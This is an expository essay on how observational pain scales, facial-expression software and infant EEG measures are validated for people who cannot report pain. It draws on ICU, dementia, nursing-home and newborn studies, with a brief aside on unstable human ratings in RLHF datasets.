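One comparison of six pain scales included 50 ventilated patients who could communicate and 100 who could not. Researchers observed them before and during a routine physical examination and suctioning of the breathing tube. During suctioning, all six scales had moderate to high correlations with the patients' own numerical ratings. The highest correlation, 0.76, was for a scale on which patients rated their own pain by choosing a face. That correlation compares two reports from the same person, so it is no evidence that an observer can detect pain. The lowest was 0.21, for the Behavioral Pain Scale during the physical examination, which could easily be chance in a group of 50.

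The researchers concluded that the scales were valid in both groups. Their evidence for the 100 patients who could not communicate was that scores rose during the procedures. This shows that the scales respond to tube suctioning, but average scores could rise even if the scales missed half the patients in pain.

The largest study of this kind tested the Behavior Pain Assessment Tool (BPAT), a list of eight behaviours such as grimacing, moaning and clenching the fists. The study, *The Behavior Pain Assessment Tool for critically ill adults* (Gélinas, Puntillo and colleagues, 2017), analysed 4,812 procedures on 3,851 patients in 192 intensive care units. About two-thirds of the patients could communicate their pain, according to Medical News Today. Their BPAT scores correlated at 0.54 with the pain intensity they reported and at 0.49 with how distressing they found the pain.

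The eight behaviours explained 35% of the variation in reported intensity and 29% of the variation in distress. If patients' intensity ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points on the 0–10 scale, knowing all eight behaviours only reduces the typical error in estimating an individual patient's rating to about 2.4 points. The tool was somewhat more useful for identifying severe pain, defined as a rating of 8 or more. With a cut-off of 3.5, its sensitivity and specificity for severe intensity and distress were between 61.8% and 75.1%. Even with a sensitivity of 75.1%, the tool would miss about a quarter of the patients who rated their pain as severe.

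Even a study this large cannot show how well the BPAT detects pain in the third of patients who could not report.

### What has to stay the same

To apply these results to people who cannot report, a tester must assume that the link between sign and feeling is the same in both groups. If c is the cut-off, this means:

P(score ≥ c | in pain, can report) = P(score ≥ c | in pain, cannot report)

P(score < c | comfortable, can report) = P(score < c | comfortable, cannot report)

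The first line means that sensitivity carries over, and the second means that specificity does. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. For example, a sedative may stop a patient who is in pain from grimacing, which lowers sensitivity, and a brain injury may stiffen the muscles of a patient who is comfortable, which lowers specificity.

The first failure is especially worrying in intensive care, because whatever stops patients from speaking often stops them from moving too. On the CPOT, a patient who does not move at all scores 0 for body movements, even though the scoring sheet reproduced in Summit Education's *The Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT)* warns that this "doesn't necessarily mean absence of pain".

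In the Montreal study, conscious patients averaged 3.7 during turning and unconscious patients 2.2, well below the cut-off. The unconscious patients may have felt less pain, but more of them had head injuries, and they were slightly more heavily sedated. Patients on sedatives without painkillers had the lowest scores of any medication group, although those sedatives do not relieve pain. Gélinas and Johnston suspected that the drugs were weakening the patients' reactions, and endorsed the advice to assume that a procedure that hurts most people also hurts patients who cannot say so.

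A drop in sensitivity can do a lot of harm without anyone noticing. In this example, a tool has a specificity of 0.9 and 400 of 1,000 patients are in pain. Its sensitivity is 0.8 in the people it was tested on but only 0.5 in the people who need it.

| Per 1,000 patients | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In pain, and flagged | 320 | 200 |
| In pain, but the result is "no pain" | 80 | 200 |
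| Comfortable, and the result is "no pain" | 540 | 540 |
| Share of "no pain" results that are wrong | 80 of 620 (13%) | 200 of 740 (27%) |

A nurse who trusted the published figures would expect about one in eight "no pain" results to be wrong, but more than one in four would be. The tool would also flag 26% of patients instead of the expected 38%. If pain is also more common among patients who cannot report it, say at 60%, then 45% of the "no pain" results would be wrong.

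The revised version for brain-injured patients was partly an attempt to fix this. Its developers dropped the top score for muscle tension, because a brain injury can itself cause stiffness, and added tearing and flushing of the face. Among 226 patients, the median score during turning was 3 whether they were conscious, partly conscious or unconscious. Gélinas and colleagues count this as an improvement on the original tool, and it probably is, but it does not prove that a given score reflects the same amount of pain in each group. If unconscious patients felt less pain, the tool would be overrating their pain. The study also left out patients whom nobody could rouse, and its sensitivity of 77% comes from just 77 patients who could report reliably.

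### Pain in the faces of people with dementia

Experiments mostly suggest that dementia strengthens facial responses to pain, unlike sedation, which dulls them. In *The facial expression of pain in patients with dementia*, Kunz, Scharmann and colleagues (2007) applied painful pressure to 42 people with dementia and 54 healthy people of similar age. They filmed the faces and coded each muscle movement. The people with dementia showed stronger facial responses, mostly of the kinds typical of pain, and these responses grew stronger as the pressure increased. Those who could rate their pain gave ratings similar to those of the healthy group. *Influence of dementia on multiple components of pain* reports the same pattern with electric shocks in 35 patients and 46 healthy people.

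The researchers concluded from the pressure experiment that facial expressions reflect pain as validly in people with dementia as in healthy people. But people with dementia showed stronger expressions at similar levels of reported pain, so a cut-off based on healthy people might flag milder pain in people with dementia. The comparison is also incomplete, because fewer of the people with dementia could rate their pain, and those who could were probably less impaired than the rest.

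A second kind of study tests whether observers can use these expressions to infer pain. Lautenbacher, Walz and Kunz (2018), in *Using observational facial descriptors to infer pain*, showed 32 nurses and 30 other people five-second clips of older adults receiving painless or painful pressure. Half of the people in the clips had mild to moderate dementia. Of 12 facial signs from existing pain scales, seven clearly separated the painful clips from the painless ones. An empty gaze and a look of disinterest were, if anything, more common in the painless clips.

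The seven signs were much worse at predicting how much pain each person reported. They explained 16% of the variation in the healthy group and 12% in the dementia group. An open mouth was a good predictor in both groups, but frowning mattered more in the healthy group and a raised upper lip mattered more in the dementia group. The observers' overall impression of the pain explained less than 1% of the variation, and nurses did no better than the other observers.

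If different signs of pain matter in dementia, a scale with items chosen on healthy people may have the wrong items. The evidence that the signs differ is weak, because each group contained only ten people, however many observers rated them, and Lautenbacher and colleagues say firm conclusions are not yet possible. The open mouth has more support, because Smrke and colleagues also list it among the signs that studies have linked to self-reported pain in dementia, but the six-item version of PAIC leaves it out.

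Lautenbacher and colleagues excluded people with advanced dementia, who could not report their pain, but were confident that their findings would extend to them. Their confidence came from earlier experiments in which such people still responded to painful pressure with typical expressions. But brief pressure on a healthy body part is not much like months of hip pain. Dementia also changes behaviour in ways unrelated to pain. Oosterman, Zwakhalen and colleagues, in *The use of facial expressions for pain assessment purposes in dementia*, warn that these changes can look like facial expressions of pain or affect how much pain shows on the face. *The Influence of Executive Functioning on Facial and Subjective Pain Responses* adds that facial expression depends to some extent on cognition, though less than speech does.

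### Software that reads those faces

A face-scanning app works only if the resident's face shows the pain and the software reads the face correctly. Such software often starts by locating landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows, and works out the expression from their positions. If it misplaces a landmark, it can miss a grimace that any visitor would notice.

Taati, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found in *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* that facial landmark software performed worse on older adults with dementia than on those without. In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019) extended the test to seven methods and to profile as well as frontal views. The gap remained after they retrained and fine-tuned the software. Reporting accuracy only for "older adults" could hide this gap, because the better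 results for those without dementia would raise the average.

Newer software seems to have narrowed the gap. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* describes a model that Rezaei and colleagues tested on videos of older people during physiotherapy. Given one frame that showed a pain expression and one that did not, the model scored the first higher 86% of the time for people with dementia and 85% of the time for those without it. But the correct answers came from a formula that adds up coded facial movements, not from the patients. The result is good evidence that software can read both groups' faces about equally well, but it does not show how often someone in pain has a face that the formula would count as pained.

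### Getting closer to the people who cannot report

Testers can make the assumption safer by choosing people closer to the target group. People with mild or moderate impairment are the easiest to find. Van der Steen and colleagues cite a hospital study in which 90% of patients with moderate dementia could complete at least two of three self-report scales. A tester could measure the tool's sensitivity separately in healthy, mildly impaired and moderately impaired people. If it fell only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78 to 0.75, about 0.7 would be a reasonable guess for severe dementia. Nobody should use the tool to rule out pain in severe dementia if its sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.65 to 0.50.

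People's reports become less reliable as their impairment worsens. Falling agreement between signs and reports could therefore mean that the signs have changed, that the reports have got worse, or both. Lautenbacher and colleagues attributed the weaker prediction in their dementia group to worsening self-report, which may be right, but their data also fit a change in expression.

Following the same people as they lose speech lets each person serve as their own comparison. If someone had noted years ago that the woman in the chair went quiet and gripped the armrest whenever she said her hip hurt, staff would now know what to look for. In dementia this takes years, and many people will die or leave the study before it ends. It is faster in intensive care, where researchers in the brain-injury study assessed 87 patients a second time after their level of consciousness changed. In either setting,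 the illness can keep changing the signs after the reports stop.

People who recover can sometimes describe what they felt while they could not speak. Gélinas and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people who had been in a coma after a head injury or cardiac arrest remembered feeling pain. Such a memory is strong evidence against a tool that gave the patient low scores throughout. It is harder to use for counting a tool's errors, because few patients could say during which procedure they felt the pain. A patient who remembers nothing may have been in pain and forgotten it, since some sedatives impair memory. People who recover may also differ from those who die or remain unable to speak.

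Each of these groups differs somewhat from the target group, but in a different way, so a tool that performs well in all of them has much better support than one tested only on alert patients after routine surgery.

### When the self-report is wrong

All these tests treat the person's own answer as correct, but it is sometimes wrong. Suppose a perfect tool is tested on 1,000 residents, 400 of them in pain. If one resident in ten in each group answers wrongly, 360 residents in pain and 60 comfortable residents report pain. The tool flags only 360 of those 420, so its sensitivity appears to be 86%. Its specificity appears to be 93%, though both are really 100%.

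Errors in the reports can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. A man in pain may deny it and keep his face still, both out of stoicism. A tool that scores facial expressions will then match his report of "no pain", and researchers will count a missed case as a success.

Researchers can remove some unreliable reports by excluding the patients likely to give them. In the brain-injury study, 95 conscious patients could report their pain while being turned, and the researchers excluded the 18 who screened positive for delirium. This made the reports a more trustworthy standard for checking the tool, but it also made the remaining patients less like the confused and unconscious people who need it.

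Asking an easier question excludes fewer people. In the Montreal study, all 30 conscious patients could answer yes or no during turning, but only nine could use the 0–10 scale. Van der Steen and colleagues showed residents the intensity scale only if they had first said yes to pain, and acknowledge that they may have missed some valid reports as a result. A resident who answered no might still have indicated some pain on the scale.

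A further problem is that a person may have no settled preference to report. Some recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train AI models on people's ratings of responses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had rated very similar material more than once. On a 100-point scale, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

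The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings differed by at least 15 points although the material was identical. They judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had made one up on the spot. These shares depend on the researchers' judgement and apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent. Carelessness could explain some cases, although they report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. But when two prompts meant the same thing, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other.

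The unstable ratings still affected the totals. In the harmfulness dataset, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Random errors would have tended to cancel out, but the inconsistent raters also tended to rate material as less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better AI model.

Tests of surrogates and preference predictors compare their judgments with the answers of competent people, so unstable answers could affect the results. Someone asked for the first time whether she would want a feeding tube may not have a settled preference, whereas someone with a broken hip has a sensation to report, even if she reports it badly. A tester can check for instability by asking the same people again some weeks later, in different words, before using their answers to judge anyone else's errors.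 This will not expose every mistake, since a man who always says he is fine because he doesn't want to be a nuisance will say so both times.

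## Testing against painful events, treatment and brain activity

Researchers can gather some evidence about a pain score without anyone reporting their pain. A needle in the heel should hurt a newborn, so the score should rise. A painkiller should reduce the pain, so the score should then fall. Pain should also produce brain activity, which researchers can record and compare with the score. These tests rely on progressively less certain assumptions, since it is easier to be sure that a needle hurts than that a drug has relieved the pain or that a brain recording reflects it.

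### Events that ought to hurt

The simplest test compares a painful procedure with a harmless one. *Behavioral Pain Scale and Critical Care Pain Observation Tool for pain evaluation*, a systematic review, describes a Canadian study of 66 trauma and neurosurgery patients in intensive care, 32 of whom could not communicate. Nurses scored them before, during and after being turned in bed, which usually hurts, and having their blood pressure measured, when a cuff squeezes the arm but does not normally cause pain. Twelve nurses used the CPOT, the intensive-care checklist, and eleven used the revised Nonverbal Pain Scale. The researchers judged the CPOT more valid. Its raters agreed more closely (0.60 to 0.97, against 0.34 to 0.92), and its scores correlated more strongly with the patients' own reports (0.44, against 0.31).

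Scales usually pass this kind of test. Gélinas and colleagues count 13 earlier studies of the CPOT and a similar scale in brain-injured patients. All 13 found higher scores during painful procedures than at rest or during harmless ones. Gélinas and colleagues found the same in their own study of 226 patients.

Inflating a blood pressure cuff is a weak comparison for turning a patient. The cuff squeezes one arm briefly and leaves the patient where he is. To turn him, two people roll him over and perhaps tug on his breathing tube, and this may wake him from light sedation. Even a patient with no pain might stiffen, reach for the tube and fight the ventilator, all of which add points on the CPOT. If the score rises during turning but not during cuff inflation, it does not respond to every touch, but it may still respond to fear, waking or effort.

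A better comparison would match the painful event in everything except the pain. *Multicentre, randomised controlled trial to investigate the effects of parental touch* (Cobo, Moultrie and colleagues, 2022) describes such a comparison for newborns, a sham heel lance. A researcher holds the usual device against the baby's foot but rotates it by 90 degrees so that the blade cannot enter the skin. The baby still feels the touch and hears the click.

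Turning a patient in bed can raise their score even if it causes no pain. To estimate how much of the rise comes from an injury, a tester can compare intensive care patients who have broken ribs with others who are there after an overdose and have no injuries. If turning raises scores by 3 points in the first group and 2.5 in the second, only about half a point is likely to come from the broken ribs. The tester would need to match the groups for sedation, which could otherwise explain the difference.

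The observer can also bias the result. A nurse who turns a man with broken ribs expects him to be in pain and may score him accordingly. To reduce this bias, researchers can film the procedures, crop the picture to the face, and have someone score the clips in random order without knowing which procedure each one shows. A face-scanning app doesn't expect pain, but it might react to a moving head or a passing hand, so its developer should test it on clips of comfortable people being moved.

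An average also doesn't show how many people respond. In *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants* (2017), Jones, Fabrizi and colleagues recorded newborns during a heel lance needed for a blood test. Only 51% showed the facial signs of pain, while 89% showed a change in heart rate or blood oxygen. On the combined score, the Premature Infant Pain Profile (PIPP), 24 of 38 babies were in the range for mild or no pain.

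Half of the babies showed no pain on their faces after the lance. An event test cannot establish whether judging by the face missed their pain or whether some of them hardly felt the lance, because the test is based on the assumption that the event hurts everyone.

### Painkillers in Norwegian nursing homes

If a score falls after a painkiller but not after a placebo, it must depend on something the painkiller changes. The best-known trial of this kind in dementia is *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances* (Husebo, Ballard and colleagues, 2011). It tested whether treating pain would calm agitated residents, on the theory that people who cannot describe pain may show it as agitation.

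The trial covered 352 residents with moderate to severe dementia in 18 Norwegian nursing homes. All were agitated, but they did not have to be in pain to take part. At the start, 57% scored 3 or more on the observational pain scale MOBID-2, the trial's threshold for clinically relevant pain.

Husebo and colleagues randomised 60 whole units because staff who have learned to treat pain cannot be expected to ignore it in half of their residents. This reduces statistical power because residents who share staff tend to resemble one another. Like AI judges that share errors, they provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The researchers planned for seven residents per unit and a correlation of 0.13 within units, so they needed 1.78 times as many people as a trial that randomised individuals would.

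For eight weeks, residents in 33 of the units received painkillers under a stepwise protocol, while the other 27 units continued their usual care. Treated residents usually started on paracetamol, up to 3 grams a day. Those already taking painkillers could move up to low-dose morphine, a buprenorphine skin patch or pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain. Of the 175 treated residents, 120 received new or increased paracetamol.

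| Measure | Difference from usual care at eight weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agitation (scale from 29 to 203) | −7.0 | −10.3 to −3.7 |
| Overall psychiatric and behavioural symptoms | −9.0 | −12.6 to −5.5 |
| Pain (MOBID-2) | −1.3 | −1.7 to −0.8 |

Agitation fell by an average of 17%, but four weeks after treatment stopped it had worsened again in the treated group. This would be expected if the drugs had been relieving pain, although stopping an opioid can also cause agitation.

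A fall in agitation does not show that pain caused the agitation. Husebo and colleagues compare their result with three trials of risperidone, an antipsychotic, which reduced agitation by 3%, 13% and 18% more than a placebo did. Risperidone is not a painkiller, so a drug can calm people without treating pain, and by about as much as this protocol did.

Opioids and pregabalin can reduce agitation by making people drowsy, but Husebo and colleagues doubt that this explains their result. They report that only 25.6% of the treated residents received sedating drugs, although their counts for morphine, buprenorphine and pregabalin add up to 55 residents, or 31%. They also report that only three dropped out because of drowsiness and nausea. Daily functioning and cognition did not worsen significantly, but the treated residents averaged 7.4 on a 30-point cognitive test, so their scores had little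 room to fall. The large share of residents on paracetamol, which is not a sedative, is better evidence against sedation. A later analysis of the trial, summarised by the University of Bergen, also singles out paracetamol as helpful for pain.

Extra attention is harder to rule out as an explanation. Some symptoms improved in the usual-care units too, and Husebo and colleagues suggest that training and support for staff may have helped. The trial had no placebo. The researchers scored residents by interviewing each one's main caregiver, and tried to keep those caregivers from knowing which treatment the unit was receiving. But new tablets at breakfast, lunch and dinner must have been hard to hide, and Husebo and colleagues accept that full blinding is difficult in a nursing home. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental-health research, advised caution about the results for this reason.

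The trial could have been a sharper test of the pain scale. If MOBID-2 measures pain, the drugs should help residents with high scores most, whereas sedation or attention would probably help residents with low scores as well. Treated residents with high scores would have to be compared with high scorers in the usual-care units, because unusually high scores tend to fall anyway. Husebo and colleagues report that changes in agitation were correlated with changes in pain, but the same caregiver answered for both scales, and an optimistic caregiver would score both lower.

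Placebo-controlled trials have given less encouraging results. Husebo and colleagues cite two. One tested paracetamol in 25 residents, who became more active and sociable but no less agitated. The other tested opioids in 47 residents, but agitation fell only in the older ones, and the trial lost many participants. A later Dutch trial compared regular paracetamol with a placebo in people with advanced dementia and a low quality of life, and found no significant effect on pain or discomfort. Even a perfect scale would have shown no effect if few of the participants had pain that paracetamol could relieve, so this result does not discredit the scales.

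Two trials of pain management in *Effectiveness of treatments for people living with severe dementia*, a systematic review, raise more doubt about the scales. In one, observed pain scores fell although the residents received no more pain medication than the comparison group. Better positioning or gentler handling may have relieved their pain, but staff may also have given lower scores because they believed that the programme worked. In the other, observed pain fell by 1.21 points compared with usual care, but estimated pain did not. If only one of these outcomes had been chosen in advance, whether the programme appeared to work would have depended on which one it was.

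A nurse can run a small version of this test on one resident. If the woman in the chair scores 3, gets paracetamol and scores 1 the next day, the drop proves little, since she might have scored 1 anyway. A pharmacist could instead prepare matching tablets for four pairs of weeks, with paracetamol in one week of each pair and a placebo in the other, in random order. If paracetamol had no effect, the chance of her average score being lower in the paracetamol week of all four pairs would be 1 in 16. She would need another safe treatment available for bad days, and her doctor would have to be unsure beforehand whether paracetamol helped her.

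### When neither the drug nor the scale is certain

Treatment tests have another weakness, which is clearest in newborns. Researchers use pain scales to test whether drugs work, but they also use those drugs to test the scales. If a score does not fall after treatment, the drug may not have relieved the pain, or the scale may not have detected the relief.

*Improving the treatment of infant pain* (Moultrie, Slater and Hartley, 2017) describes three large placebo-controlled trials of morphine for ventilated babies having their airways suctioned. Two found lower PIPP pain scores with morphine, but in one of them the effect was inconsistent over time and too small to matter clinically. The third found no effect on any of three behavioural scales, which agreed poorly with one another. These results could mean that morphine does little to relieve pain from suctioning or that the scales are poor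 at detecting relief.

In the third trial, staff also gave morphine to 40% of the placebo group because those babies seemed uncomfortable. This was humane, but it makes any effect of morphine harder to detect. If morphine lowered a score by 2 points, the expected difference between the groups would be only 1.2 points with these extra doses. Any ethical trial must plan for such rescue doses, so it needs more participants.

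The best drug for testing a scale is therefore one whose effect does not depend on the scale. A local anaesthetic is a good candidate because it blocks nerve signals where staff apply it and should not make the patient drowsy. If the skin is numb and the score still rises as usual, the score is probably measuring something other than pain from the skin.

### A design that crosses events with drugs

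A tester can separate several of these explanations by combining the two kinds of test. Suppose a resident has a sore hip that hurts when she stands up each morning. She also hates having her face washed, which does not move her hip. On some days she receives a painkiller, and on others a matching placebo. Raters score video clips of both events without knowing which tablet she took. Both events would happen anyway, so the study adds no painful event.

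In this example, her fear or annoyance adds 4 points to her score on a scale that measures any distress, and the pain of standing adds another 4. A good painkiller removes the pain but leaves the fear or annoyance. A sedative halves the signs of distress she shows, whatever their cause.

| Scale and drug | Standing, placebo | Standing, drug | Face wash, placebo | Face wash, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
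| Pain scale, good painkiller | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distress scale, good painkiller | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distress scale, sedative | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Pain scale, sedative | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On a distress scale, a painkiller and a sedative both reduce her score for standing from 8 to 4. Only her score for the face wash distinguishes the two drugs, because the painkiller leaves it at 4 and the sedative reduces it to 2. That she scores 4 for a face wash without either drug also shows that the scale is not specific to pain.

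The last row shows that if a scale responds only to signs of pain, this design cannot distinguish a sedative that hides half the signs from a painkiller that relieves half the pain. The face wash produces no signs on such a scale for the sedative to suppress.

Researchers who study animals have to rely on event and treatment tests, because no animal can report its pain. Vets use grimace scales, which score changes in an animal's face, such as narrowed eyes or flattened ears. To validate a scale, a researcher can score animals before and after an operation they need, with and without a painkiller. It also helps to record the animals with no person present. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli researchers develop AI that can detect hidden pain in horses* (2026), the developer of software that looks for pain in videos of horses says that horses hide signs of pain when people are present. The developers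 can compare the software's explanations with experts' assessments, but the experts may have misread the signs.

### Sugar water and the newborn brain

Brain recordings might reveal pain that a drug has hidden. Researchers tested sugar water this way in a trial at University College Hospital in London, published in 2010. Hospitals often give newborns sugar water before a blood test, and in many earlier trials it had reduced crying and grimacing. Moultrie and colleagues cite a review of 74 studies and more than 7,000 infants that concluded it was effective for short procedures.

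The London researchers randomly assigned 59 newborns to receive half a millilitre of 24% sucrose solution or sterile water two minutes before a heel lance they needed anyway. Neither the staff nor the parents knew which liquid each baby had received. The main outcome was the size of a particular brain response to the lance, which the researchers recorded with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They also measured the PIPP score and the reflex that pulls the leg away. They had usable brain recordings from 20 babies in the sucrose group and 24 in the water group.

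| Outcome | Sucrose | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Average PIPP score | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| No change in facial expression | 7 of 20 | 0 of 24 |
| Average size of brain response (95% confidence interval) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) |
| Leg reflex | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the bands that Jones and colleagues use, a score of 8.5 is moderate pain and 5.8 is mild or no pain. A nurse who saw only the scores would conclude that sucrose had relieved pain. But the researchers concluded that sucrose might not be an effective painkiller and that nobody should interpret the lower scores as pain relief.

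On their reading, sucrose changes how babies behave without changing how much the needle hurts. Practical Ethics, a blog from the University of Oxford, compares this with a muscle-blocking drug, which stops patients from showing pain but doesn't reduce it. Moultrie and colleagues add that measures of brain and spinal activity seem to be more sensitive than facial expression, so the EEG is unlikely to have missed an effect that showed in the babies' faces.

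First10EM's *sucrose is not a pain medication*, by an emergency doctor, argues that sucrose does not reduce pain in toddlers or school-age children, and therefore does not work in anyone who can report pain. The findings in school-age children are useful evidence, but most toddlers cannot reliably rate their pain, so evidence about them depends on the behaviour in dispute. Sweet tastes may also affect newborns differently from older children.

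The main objection to this reading is that the trial was small. The published intervals are consistent with a true brain response anywhere from about 0.05 lower with sucrose than with water to about 0.09 higher. Since the average response with water was 0.08, the trial could not rule out that sucrose reduced the response by half. Practical Ethics reports that an editorial published with the trial made a similar objection and added that the researchers had measured too small an area of the brain for too short a time.

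Other recordings have not settled the matter. In *Nociception and the neonatal brain*, Gursul, Hartley and Slater (2019) review several studies that used near-infrared light to measure blood flow and oxygen in babies' brains. Two found that sugar solutions made babies calmer without reducing the brain's response to pain, while another found that glucose weakened or blocked that response. An EEG study also found that sucrose reduced a change in activity over the right front of the brain. Gursul and colleagues give the London trial more weight because its researchers compared the lance with a harmless stimulus and analysed only the part of the response that was specific to the lance. Slater worked on both the trial and the review, but the argument is a good one, because a calmer baby might well show less brain activity that is not specific to the lance.

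Another interpretation is that sucrose does provide some relief. The intensity of pain and its unpleasantness can change separately. *Trial of Repeated Analgesia with Kangaroo Mother Care (TRAKC Trial)*, a study protocol, associates intensity with the part of the brain that registers touch, and unpleasantness with areas nearer the front. It suggests that sucrose probably changes the unpleasantness. The signal from the heel would then arrive at full strength but bother the baby less. The sweet taste might also give pleasure that makes up for some of the pain without reducing it.

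This would explain the results, but there is little direct evidence for it. Nobody has a validated measure of how unpleasant a newborn finds a needle, so the main evidence that sucrose makes it less unpleasant is that the baby cries less. Gursul and colleagues also point out that repeated pain may harm the developing brain. If sucrose leaves the brain's response to the needle unchanged, it may not prevent that harm even if the baby feels better.

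More behavioural trials would not show which of these readings is right, because both predict lower scores. *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*, a recent overview of systematic reviews, finds that sucrose probably lowers PIPP scores after a heel prick by about 1.7 points at 30 seconds and 2.1 points at one minute. The 30-second reduction was 1.9 points in premature babies and 0.9 in full-term babies, though the effect in full-term babies could have been zero.

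### Stress, morphine and a parent's touch

Jones and colleagues compared brain activity with behaviour in 56 newborns, without giving any treatment. They also measured background stress from the hormone cortisol in saliva and from small variations in heart rate. Across all the babies with usable recordings, the brain response had a correlation of 0.36 with the PIPP score, so even in ordinary conditions each measure explains only about 13% of the variation in the other.

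Babies with more cortisol had larger brain responses, but their faces were no more expressive. Among the 28 babies with cortisol results, the correlation between brain response and facial expression was 0.60 in the half with less cortisol and 0.14 in the half with more. Jones and colleagues conclude that stress disrupts the link between brain and behaviour.

That conclusion is less certain than the two correlations make it seem. With only 14 babies in each half, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the true correlations were equal. There is better evidence that higher cortisol goes with a larger brain response, although it is also based on a small sample, of 28 babies.

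If it is right, two newborns could have the same pain score while one has a much stronger brain response. Stress tends to make pain worse in adults, so the stressed baby may be in more pain. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that stress might also enlarge the brain response without affecting the pain, and they warn against interpreting the size of the response simply as the intensity of the pain.

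Slater, Hartley and colleagues (2017), in *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, planned to give 156 infants oral morphine or a placebo before a heel lance and an eye examination for premature babies. The two main outcomes were the brain response to the lance and the pain score after the eye examination. They could not use the brain response for the eye examination because nobody can identify exactly when it starts to hurt. Gursul and colleagues report that the trial stopped early because morphine caused serious breathing problems. Neither the brain response nor the pain scores differed between the groups, but too few infants had taken part to show whether morphine relieved their pain.

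Gentle touch seemed more promising in two small studies described by Cobo and colleagues. A researcher stroked newborns with a soft brush before a painful stimulus, at about 3 centimetres a second, the speed that best activates certain nerve fibres in the skin. Both studies found a smaller brain response. Neither found a significant change in the clinical pain score, but they were too small to test for one. Cobo and colleagues then planned a trial with 112 newborns, in which a parent stroked the baby's leg for ten seconds either just before the lance or afterwards. The completed trial did not find that stroking beforehand significantly reduced the brain response. A parent's hand may work less well than the researcher's brush, or the early results may have been partly due to chance.

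| What changed | Behavioural pain score | Brain response |
|---|---|---|
| Sucrose | Lower | No significant change |
| More background stress | No clear change | Larger |
| Stroking with a brush (small studies) | No significant change | Smaller |
| Oral morphine (trial stopped early) | No difference found | No difference found |
| Local anaesthetic on the skin | Mixed results across studies | Smaller after mild experimental stimuli |

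Sucrose lowers the behavioural score but seems not to change the brain response, while brushing lowered the brain response but not the behavioural score. The two measures therefore cannot both accurately measure a single quantity called pain, and the table alone does not show which one to trust.

### What the brain measure was checked against

The EEG needs validating too, even though it records activity in the organ that feels the pain. Newborns cannot confirm that either an EEG response or a grimace reflects pain. Practical Ethics warns against giving the EEG extra weight just because it is easier to quantify and needs impressive equipment.

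Gursul and colleagues explain that researchers built the current version from EEG recordings of full-term babies, taken after heel lances and milder experimental stimuli. From these they extracted a template, the typical shape of the brain response that appears about half a second after the lance. A computer scales the template up or down to fit each new recording, and the scale factor is the baby's score.

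Hartley, Duff and colleagues, in *Nociceptive brain activity as a measure of analgesic efficacy in infants*, report that painful stimulation evokes this activity and that painkilling treatment reduces it. The evidence, as the two reviews describe it, is of several kinds:

- The response follows a painful stimulus but not a sound, a flash of light or a harmless touch.
- It grows with the intensity of the stimulus.
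- The template worked in four further groups of infants, and researchers at other institutions have fitted it to their own recordings.
- A local anaesthetic on the skin makes the response smaller.
- It has some correlation with facial expression and with the leg reflex.

Most of this list consists of event tests and treatment tests, the same kinds of evidence that support the behavioural scales. The brain measure does better on some of these tests. The harmless events used for comparison are more varied than the blood-pressure cuff used with the scales, and the measure responds more clearly to local anaesthetic. However, it has never been tested against a better criterion than the scales have.

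The last item on the list could make the argument circular. Researchers cannot use the brain measure's correlation with facial expression to support it, and then use the measure to show that facial expression is misleading, without explaining why they could trust the face the first time. They can drop that item, though, because the others don't depend on facial expression. A heel lance injures the skin and a local anaesthetic numbs it, whatever the baby's face does. These tests give good reason to believe that the template measures how strongly the brain responds to a painful stimulus.

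Inferring what the baby feels from this takes another step, which local anaesthetic cannot test because it stops the signal in the skin. Any measure of the incoming signal would fall, whether or not it had anything to do with feeling. A better test would use a treatment that leaves the signal unchanged but alters how much it bothers the person, as sucrose does on the second reading. Nobody knows whether the template would detect that kind of relief. If it would not, the unchanged brain response in the London trial shows only that sucrose did not block the signal.

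The evidence linking brain activity to feeling therefore comes mainly from adults. Gursul and colleagues write that adults' reports of pain correlate strongly with brain activity, but Jones and colleagues write that the kind of EEG response they measured is not directly related to adults' reports. Even a close relationship in adults might not hold in a brain that is still developing.

The template also covers a narrow range of pain. Moultrie and colleagues note that researchers had validated it only for brief stimuli in babies of about 34 to 43 weeks' gestation. They also note that one second of activity at one electrode cannot represent the whole experience. The template needs a stimulus with a precise starting time, so it could not measure the ache in an old woman's hip. For longer-lasting pain, Gursul and colleagues suggest looking at changes in EEG rhythms, some of which predict adults'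 pain ratings. They also describe a pattern of activity in brain scans that distinguishes painful from painless states in adults, and propose developing one for infants.

Brain recordings are still useful when there is an obvious reason why behaviour might mislead. Gursul and colleagues report that sedated infants can show a brain response to a painful procedure even though their visible reactions are weaker, so a low behavioural score in such a baby is poor evidence of comfort. Inferring from a missing brain response that a baby feels no pain is riskier, because noise in a single recording may hide the response. In the study by Jones and colleagues, a third of the babies showed no clear brain response to the heel lance, but few people would conclude that those babies did not feel it.

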